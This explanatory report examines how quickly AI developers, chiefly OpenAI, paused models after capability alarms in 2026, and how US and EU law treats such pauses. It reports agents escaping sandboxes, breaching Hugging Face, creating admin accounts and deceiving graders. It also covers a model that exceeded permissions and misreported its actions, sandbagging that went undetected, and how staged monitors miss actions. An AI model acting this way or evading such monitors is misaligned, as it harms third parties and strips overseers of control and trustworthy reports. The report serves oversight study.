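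Altman and Brockman want the first of these thresholds to depend mainly on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing. They observe that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Under such a threshold, a developer whose next model was too opaque would have to wait, even if nobody had shown that the model could build a weapon or break into a network. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the cautious standard does.

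Perplexity would be one of the main measures of capability. Engineers can calculate it often and easily during pretraining, so a developer could set a limit before the run and stop on the day the model reached it, without weeks of expert testing. The limit would work much less well during reinforcement learning, because perplexity may miss what a model gains then. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal therefore also relies on other evaluations.

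The proposal doesn't yet require anyone to stop. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman gave no figure for the first limit and didn't say who would check compliance. They also didn't say that OpenAI would observe a limit on its own while the industry negotiated. OpenAI could have made the idea more credible by choosing a perplexity score for its next model and promising to stop there until it had demonstrated adequate monitoring.

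Amodei and OpenAI's leaders differ most over who should have the power to enforce a pause. Amodei wants legislation that lets the government block training and deployment, while Altman and Brockman want developers to work together on common standards, mainly because OpenAI often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals are being equally careful. A voluntary agreement would address this problem only if each company could verify that the others had stopped, and it still could not stop a developer that refused to join.

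## How long did each stage take when OpenAI's Astra crossed its top cyber threshold?

OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra about a day after provisionally finding that the model might be Critical, and took almost four weeks to confirm the finding. It published most of the relevant dates itself.

### From the first results to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It based this conclusion on evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security requirements. OpenAI later dated the finding to 7 August, a difference of a day at most.

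| Date in 2026 | What happened | Moment | Days since the provisional finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Evaluations show large gains in coding and hacking | t1, exact day unpublished | A few days before |
| 6 August (night) | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical | t2 at the latest | 0 |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces a pause of Astra work below the new security standard | t3 at the latest | 1 |
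| 18 August | OpenAI reports that a significant number of workloads are still paused | t4 for those workloads, at the latest | 12 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large RL run | – | 22 |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical | – | 26 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra | – | 28 |

The table has no t5 because OpenAI gave no date on which it confirmed that all work covered by the order had stopped.

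The decision stage may have lasted longer than the one day between the finding and the announcement, because an evaluator could have reported a possible crossing two or three days before the company reached its conclusion. Even so, OpenAI probably took less than a week from the first worrying score to the order.

OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause or whether its Safety Advisory Group met first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does report that the company's leadership approved the release after a recommendation from the group.

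If OpenAI had waited for proof, the order could have come as much as 25 days later.

### When did Astra gain the capability?

OpenAI's announcements don't show when Astra first became capable enough to count as Critical (t0). The company did not identify the checkpoints it tested in early August or give the date of its previous cyber test, so there is no dated result below the threshold to count from.

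OpenAI had AI agents with similar skills by 11 July, almost four weeks before the finding about Astra. That day, agents running mainly on another internal model used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Astra took no part in the attack, so the date is only weak evidence of when Astra might have gained such skills.

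Astra could also have crossed the threshold after the provisional finding. Some Astra training met the new security requirements and continued in August, so the version OpenAI assessed for its confirmation may have been stronger than the one that led to the provisional finding. In that case, the restrictions began before the model became Critical, as a warning level is meant to ensure.

### What OpenAI measured

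A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a range of automated tests. Irregular, a security company, ran others.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
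| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks, succeeding at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These scores show a large improvement, but none corresponds directly to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's expert assessments came closer to testing it. Specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it direct up to 64 subagents. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas.

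Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

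It is a matter of judgement whether this evidence meets the definition. OpenAI described full successes against only one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to "many" systems. Irregular found that Astra could break into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of Irregular's "Elite" challenges.

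The difference may be due to the choice of targets or to how much time and computing power Astra had. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, but a company keen to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's results and kept Astra at High.

### Why confirmation took 26 days

OpenAI has not explained why it needed until 1 September, but running the tests probably took only a small part of that time. The successful expert runs described above took about 53 hours in total, less than a tenth of the 26 days, though failed runs, preparation and checking would have added to this.

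A more likely cause is that OpenAI's existing tests had become too easy. The company had retired two tests it used to assess High capability because models scored so well on them. Astra then scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks.

That perfect score was also suspect, because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed V8 flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws. The new test covers flaws disclosed between June and August, so OpenAI must have been working on it until shortly before the provisional finding, or after it.

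OpenAI could have done some of this preparation earlier. It had been treating its newest models as High in cybersecurity since February, so it had about six months to prepare tests for the next level. A test of recently disclosed flaws has to be updated regularly, but the company could have had the software, graders and expert teams ready.

The 26 days are also an upper limit, because OpenAI may have reached its conclusion before announcing it. On 26 August, OpenAI still wrote that Astra-class models "may" have Critical capabilities. If that reflected its view at the time, it confirmed the finding between 20 and 26 days after the provisional one. It had little reason to hurry, because the restrictions were already in place and Astra could not go on sale until its safeguards were ready.

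### Which work stopped, and when?

OpenAI restricted several activities in the same few weeks, for overlapping reasons.

| Measure | Main cause | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of Astra work below the new security standard | Provisional Critical finding | 7 August | When each workload met the standard |
| Two-week pause in RL training of the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | Between 19 July and 4 August | Between 2 and 18 August |
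| Hold on the largest RL run | Hugging Face incident and concern about more capable models | Unpublished | 28 August |
| Delay of Astra's release | Provisional Critical finding | 7 August | 3 September |

OpenAI did not say when the two-week pause started in its posts of 18 August, 26 August or 1 September. The range in the table is based on two dates: OpenAI detected the agents' activity on 19 July and described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause began before 24 July, it ended before OpenAI reached any finding about Astra.

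The two-week pause, which covered some Astra training, is poor evidence of how quickly OpenAI responds to a capability threshold because its causes are hard to separate completely. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but OpenAI later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems.

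The order of 7 August is better evidence, but it did not stop all work at the same time. Some Astra training and evaluation already met the requirements and could continue. Other work had to stop until engineers moved it to more secure systems, and a significant number of workloads had still not been moved on 18 August. OpenAI did not say whether the affected jobs had stopped within minutes of the order or over several days.

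The largest RL run was for future versions of Astra. If OpenAI put it on hold at the start of the two-week pause, the hold lasted between 24 and 40 days. On 26 August, the company said it was still testing its safeguards and looking for more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Two days later, it restarted the run, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

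OpenAI resumed work on a successor to Astra four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it published alignment results for Astra but none for the restarted run. Outsiders could not tell what the smaller tests had shown or how close the company had come to extending the hold.

### Did the framework work?

In the framework's favor, OpenAI acted before it had proof. It had defined the Critical level long before Astra existed, and once it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it imposed restrictions within a day. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development because of safety concerns.

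OpenAI also used the delay to improve Astra's safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing companies looked for ways to defeat the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI planned to restrict the most advanced features to a small group of testers.

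Critics can reply that the pause was much narrower than it sounded. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that most research and deployment continued. OpenAI itself wrote the security requirements, decided which work met them, and judged when Astra was safe enough to release. It announced the requirements together with the pause, so it never had to stop all development while working out what a Critical model would need.

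The evidence behind the release also had gaps. Britain's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and couldn't finish testing how well people could monitor the model when it worked as an agent. OpenAI's own alignment tests looked reassuring. In one set of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. But on 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

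This warning was justified. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute later found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. The results show that a model can pass its developer's tests of whether it stays within its permissions but do worse on someone else's.

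The quick decision was commendable, but the framework may not be the only reason for its speed. OpenAI had been tightening security since the Hugging Face incident, and a member of its technical staff said earlier in the week of the finding that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". When the Astra results arrived, engineers were already building much of what the company needed. A developer starting from scratch might take weeks to design comparable controls, and would meanwhile have to choose between halting completely and continuing without them.

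The framework probably affected Astra's release more than OpenAI's security. After July, the company had good reason to protect its research systems whatever the new model could do. But without a published threshold, it would have had much less reason to announce an uncertain finding about an unreleased product and delay its launch.

The critics are right that the pause was not binding. OpenAI chose a demanding interpretation of the evidence in August, but no outsider could have stopped it from choosing a weaker one or releasing Astra a week earlier.

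### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, it announced that it had shelved the launch because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The problem was the model's behaviour rather than a newly crossed capability threshold. In tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions, and it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

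Some of these faults may be connected to what made the model useful. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. An agent that persists through obstacles may also be more likely to ignore a restriction. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged a trade-off.

The GPT-6.1 Astra delay is stronger evidence of restraint than the first Astra delay. OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards 28 days after the provisional finding. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it called off a planned launch the day before its developer conference and set no new date. On 18 November, 51 days later, OpenAI still cited the model as one it was holding back.

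The decision covered only the release, and OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model. It was separate from OpenAI's September pause in training, which ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased when training resumed.

OpenAI did not say when its staff first saw the worrying results, so it's impossible to calculate how long this decision took. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but did not give a score it would have to reach. If OpenAI eventually releases a version of GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the model has improved or the company has lowered the bar.

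## How fast can a model be stopped once an alarm is raised?

OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a training run by hand in September 2026, after its automatic stop failed. In July it needed ten days to shut down every known copy of a family of models whose agents had broken into another company's systems. In both cases staff had already received the alarm, so earlier detection would not have made the stop itself faster.

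### What has to stop

A model can be running in many places at once. During a reinforcement learning run, some machines run copies of the model as it attempts tasks, while others update its weights. Meanwhile, evaluators may be testing an earlier checkpoint, employees may be writing code with another, and the public may have access to a third. Ending the training job does not stop the copies that evaluators, employees and the public are using.

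| Activity | What staff have to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | End the job and keep the latest checkpoint | Another run may be training a model derived from the same one |
| Tests | End current tests and block new ones | A scheduled test may start again by itself |
| Internal use | Cut off employees and automated systems | Staff may overlook a copy that few people use |
| Public access | Withdraw the model or restrict what it can do | Customers lose a service they depend on |
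| Saved copies | Move the weights to restricted storage and remove other copies | Anyone who still has a copy can start it again |

Agents can also leave things behind after their job ends. After the July breach, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on OpenAI's systems, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Training is the least disruptive of these activities to interrupt, because engineers can resume from the last checkpoint. If the system saves one every four hours, a sudden stop loses an average of two hours of work, plus the time the machines stand idle. Withdrawing a public model is more disruptive, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them.

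A developer can also stop a single task. OpenAI released Astra with monitors that automatically halt activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through a customer's own software ends. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent has been running for a long time. These mistakes are tolerable because each affects only one task. Halting a whole training run by mistake is much more disruptive, so staff will want better evidence before they do it.

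Each activity also needs someone with the authority to stop it and someone with the authority to restart it. OpenAI said after the July breach that it would clarify who makes these decisions. It makes sense to let many people stop an activity but only a few restart it, because stopping a harmless run wastes some computing time, while restarting a dangerous one could undo the whole response.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

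On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described a new monitoring system for its own research. It works in five steps:

1. Activation classifiers, which are small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, check every token the model generates.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the full sequence of its actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
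3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the activity.
4. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night.
5. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

If everything works, the decision to pause comes within an hour after the system flags the problem. That hour doesn't include any delay before the problem is detected or the time needed to carry out the stop.

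The fifth step applies the cautious standard of proof to a model's behaviour. This rule is much firmer than anything in OpenAI's process for capability thresholds, which has no time limits.

However, the suspicious activity can continue while staff investigate. In the earlier hypothetical example, pausing was worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded 5 per cent. On those figures, waiting 30 minutes makes sense only if fewer than one in 20 of these top-priority alarms are genuine. The threshold should arguably be lower, since a model that has just crossed a security boundary is more dangerous than one that has only done well on a test.

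OpenAI's August post leaves the pause to the staff on call, although *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as automatic. OpenAI was still building a system to end tests if nobody answered a page, and tools to halt every test of a given type across the company. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

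The monitors work in stages because false alarms would otherwise overwhelm the staff. Suppose agents complete 100,000 sessions a day and the first detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. If staff were paged about every flag, they would get 1,000 false alarms a day. If a second stage clears 99 per cent of these and a third clears 90 per cent of the remainder, staff get one false alarm a day. But each stage can also miss a real violation. If each stage catches 95 per cent of the violations it checks and the misses are independent, the three stages together catch only 86 per cent.

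Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored, although this varies considerably between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to updating its weights. If inference accounts for 60 per cent of the computation in an RL run, monitoring adds 12 per cent to the total, and a 100-day run takes 112 days on the same machines. The developer loses almost as much time on every such run as it would in a two-week pause.

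OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI provisionally found that Astra might be Critical, and it has since required the monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and left out the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

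### The alarms before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and the summary it published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before or after the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get past their isolation and reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices | 46 before |
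| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and takes a compromised service offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents get past their isolation again | 3 before |
| 11 July | The breach of Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | 5 after |
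| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and blocks the test completely | 9 after |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the model family has stopped, and lock its weights | 12 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives | 14 after |
| 29 July | Staff find another checkpoint from the family and shut it down | 18 after |

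The team that noticed the first warning signs in May apparently failed to alert the right people. The leaders who handled the July incident either did not know that agents had been communicating with each other without permission or did not realise how much it mattered.

The alert of 27 June is more troubling. Responders traced the activity to the right test and found that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. They had most of the relevant facts two weeks before the breach and still let the test continue. Under the August rules, they would have had to pause the test within half an hour if the system had given the alert the highest priority, because they had established that the alarm was real.

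OpenAI intervened on 5 July, but it treated the problem mainly as a fault in its software. It repaired the affected service, removed the credentials that agents had obtained and restarted the tests two days later. The models hadn't changed, and within a day they had found another way out. The decision to restart therefore mattered as much as the decision to stop. The breach might not have happened if staff had been required to explain the models' behaviour, as well as fix the flaw they had used, before resuming the tests.

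OpenAI took 54 days to get from the first unauthorised internet access to the decisive alert, and ten more to finish shutting the models down. Most of the tests stopped quickly once the company understood what had happened, and the remaining delay came from finding everything else that had to be shut down. On 23 July, staff reported that all work with the model family had stopped, but a checkpoint that received little traffic stayed available for another six days. To stop all its models, a developer needs a complete list of them, and OpenAI's list was missing at least one.

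### The automatic stop that failed

OpenAI responded much faster on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its isolation and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

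Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. One plausible explanation is that staff expected the system to halt anything serious, so they assumed a run that was still going was safe. An automatic stop can slow people down this way if they rely on it and it fails without alerting them.

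If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but neither assumption addressed whether the run would stop after an alert.

Developers could test this in advance by regularly triggering a false alarm on a small training run, without warning the people on call, and measuring how long the last process takes to end. Such a drill would probably have exposed the faulty stop, and would have cost far less than the pause that followed.

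OpenAI's incident report dates this incident to Sunday, 20 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, wrote on 26 September that it had happened the previous weekend. Some reports wrongly give the date as 2 September, which was a Wednesday.

OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but took it seriously because it was the first since the security improvements that followed the Hugging Face breach. Although the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour, OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run with better alignment training.

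### How long did the wider pauses last?

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further security testing.

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October. The Tribune reports an 11-day pause, which is correct if counted from 20 September, when the affected run stopped. But OpenAI decided on the wider pause some time later, announcing it on about 25 September, so it lasted between six and 11 days.

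The security testing was worthwhile. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. If the company had fixed only the original gap and restarted the next day, it would have been training its most capable models in an environment with other ways out. It said it had also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. OpenAI alone judged that it had met its conditions. The Straits Times reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after the event.

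The response in July and August was similar, with a broad halt followed by a slow, selective restart. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

The two-week pause in RL training covered only the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI separately stopped work on the model mainly responsible for the breach, a research prototype it never meant to release. It used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring.

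Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, it stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own evaluations. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. By 31 August it had resumed most RL training, but some of these environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

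Anthropic was slow to pause. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). If the pauses began around the time of the disclosure, they came three to four months after the earliest incident. OpenAI began halting its tests eight days after the Hugging Face breach started, although its response looks slower if the warnings in May and June are counted.

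During the pause, Anthropic added real-time monitoring. Nolan reports that the new tool automatically blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task, and then alerts a person. Under OpenAI's August rules, the alert comes before the stop. Anthropic's order is safer when the alarm is genuine, because nobody has to make a decision while the model is still active. But cybersecurity tests require a model to attack things, so automatic blocking will ruin legitimate tests if the tool can't distinguish the assigned target from the surrounding system.

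Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job. Neither company had a comparable rule for when to pause and restart training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

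### Would OpenAI's new monitors have prevented the breach?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On that timeline, even if staff had responded as slowly as they did on 20 September, they would have stopped the tests more than 20 hours before the breach.

The claim is plausible, partly because the agents made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The agents wrote openly there about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI also found that a separate safety system, already used in its products, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

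But OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied, and it says it used what it learned from its investigation to help its monitoring recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. Doing well on that incident is therefore much weaker evidence than doing well on a new one. Success on a known attack also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise in an ordinary week, and staff who receive too many will start to dismiss alarms.

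The incident of 20 September is better evidence, because OpenAI could not have adjusted its monitors for it in advance. The monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes. It is only one case, though, and a developer is more likely to know about the incidents its monitors caught than the ones they missed. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

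An alarm also has to lead to a stop. OpenAI had a genuine alarm on 27 June, 14 days before the breach, but its staff decided to carry on. The 30-minute rule might therefore have done more to prevent the breach than the new monitors.

The claim may also apply less well to newer models. Altman and Brockman have acknowledged that models are becoming harder to monitor as they become more capable. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This suggests that a monitor that worked on the July agents could miss a similar plan by Astra, although the tests don't show that Astra hides its actions in normal use.

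How much this matters depends partly on how many unauthorised actions the model takes. Suppose the chance that a monitor notices each one falls from 90 to 50 per cent. If the model takes five and the misses are independent, the monitor still notices at least one 97 per cent of the time. The July agents took far more than five. But the misses won't be independent if the model has learned to leave its real intentions out of its reasoning. And a model that needs only one action to do serious damage would escape detection half the time.

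OpenAI has some protection against this, because it runs classifiers on the model's internal activations and its investigators check what the model does with its tools. Neither method depends entirely on what the model writes about its plans. OpenAI could make its claim more convincing by having outsiders stage new incidents without telling the monitoring team what to expect, then publishing how many the monitors caught and how quickly.

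### Why monitoring can't replace checkpoint tests

Monitoring detects only what a model does, so developers need capability tests to measure what else it could do. A model that has learned to write dangerous computer viruses will not trigger an alarm if users only ask it to work on spreadsheets. A developer with perfect monitoring could therefore have a model over a capability threshold for months without knowing it.

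In the invented 100-day training run, the model gained a dangerous hacking skill on day 30. If there is a 10 per cent chance each day that the model uses the skill and the monitor notices, the first alarm comes after ten days on average. This is about as fast as testing a checkpoint every fortnight, which takes nine days on average. If the daily chance is 1 per cent, the average wait is 100 days, and the chance of an alarm in the remaining 70 days of the run is only about 50 per cent. The daily chance depends largely on the training tasks, so monitoring gives reasonable early warning of hacking skills in a run full of hacking tasks, but poor warning of almost everything else.

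Monitoring is better than testing at catching abilities that nobody thought to test. OpenAI designed its July tests to measure agents working separately, but the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and together they could do much more than any of them alone. A test of a single agent would have underestimated what the group could do, however often OpenAI ran it.

More frequent checkpoint tests reduce the time between a capability appearing and a test showing it, while monitoring reduces the time between a model's first unauthorised action and somebody noticing. The latter delay fell from weeks in the Hugging Face case to 15 minutes in September. Monitoring can also help confirm that a stop is complete, because a monitor that covers every copy of a model will show whether any of them is still producing output. OpenAI might have found its last checkpoint sooner with such a monitor.

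A developer could let an alarm trigger an unscheduled test. If a monitor detects a model breaking out of a sandbox, evaluators could start testing the latest checkpoint's hacking skills the same day. A two-day test would give them a result by the end of the second day, even if the next scheduled test were three months away.

Capability tests need monitoring too, since the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents all happened during cybersecurity tests. Evaluators remove a model's safeguards, give it difficult targets and let it work for a long time. An escape is most likely, and would do the most damage, under these conditions. A developer that tests more often to shorten the detection stage will create these conditions more often, so it first needs a reliable way to stop a test.

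## Can laws or outsiders make a pause binding?

To make a pause binding, an outsider must be told that a model may have crossed a threshold, be able to inspect the model and the company's evidence, and have the power to order a stop. Laws in the EU and three US states mostly provide the first of these, and their deadlines apply to accidents rather than capabilities. Only the EU's law includes the power to take a model off the market. Without such a law, the US government used export controls to take a model off the market within hours in June 2026.

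### What the laws require

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | When a large developer must disclose a crossed threshold with no incident | Outside inspection | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Around the time of release | The Commission can test the model | Sale and use in the EU, but not explicitly training |
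| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | At release, or in a three-monthly summary of risks from internal use | No audit requirement | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | At release | No audit requirement | Nothing |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | At release, or in a periodic summary of risks from internal use | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Nothing |

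California's law was the first of the three state laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
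- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A worrying test result isn't on the list, so a developer that finds in a test that its model can break into well-defended networks has no 15-day or 24-hour deadline to report it. Only a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. On a three-month schedule, the state would hear of a new assessment after 45 days on average and 90 at most.

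At the invented developer described earlier, staff recognised a possible crossing on day 14, the chief executive ordered a pause on day 18, and a security team confirmed the stop on day 20. If a crossing counted as an incident, Illinois's 72-hour limit would require a report by day 17, before the chief executive had decided. California's 15-day limit would allow the company to wait until day 29, nine days after the pause had taken effect.

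### Can a state enforce a company's own promise to pause?

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a company that promised to halt development at a certain threshold and carried on would break the law. California's Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This improves on a voluntary promise, but the penalty is small. In the earlier illustration, a pause cost $10 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal the cost of pausing for about 2.4 hours.

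A company that didn't want to pause could also weaken its pause clause first. SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but doesn't require the state's approval.

The state would also struggle to find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. The criticism is fair, although the law does protect staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. An employee who sees a company ignore its own threshold could be the state's quickest source.

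The governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to be able to shut their models down. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 53 has neither a "kill switch" requirement nor a rigid testing regime.

New York and Illinois followed California's approach but shortened the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company therefore can't wait until a long investigation ends to start counting.

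Illinois also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and give the full report to the state on request. An annual audit is too slow to form part of the response to a test result. If a company ignored its pause clause, the next audit would begin about six months later on average. The prospect of an audit might still discourage a company from ignoring the clause.

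The Illinois law at least covers models that a company hasn't released. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires a large developer's framework to address risks from internal use, including a model getting around its overseers. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists audits, reports and civil penalties, but no power to halt a model.

### What the European Commission can do

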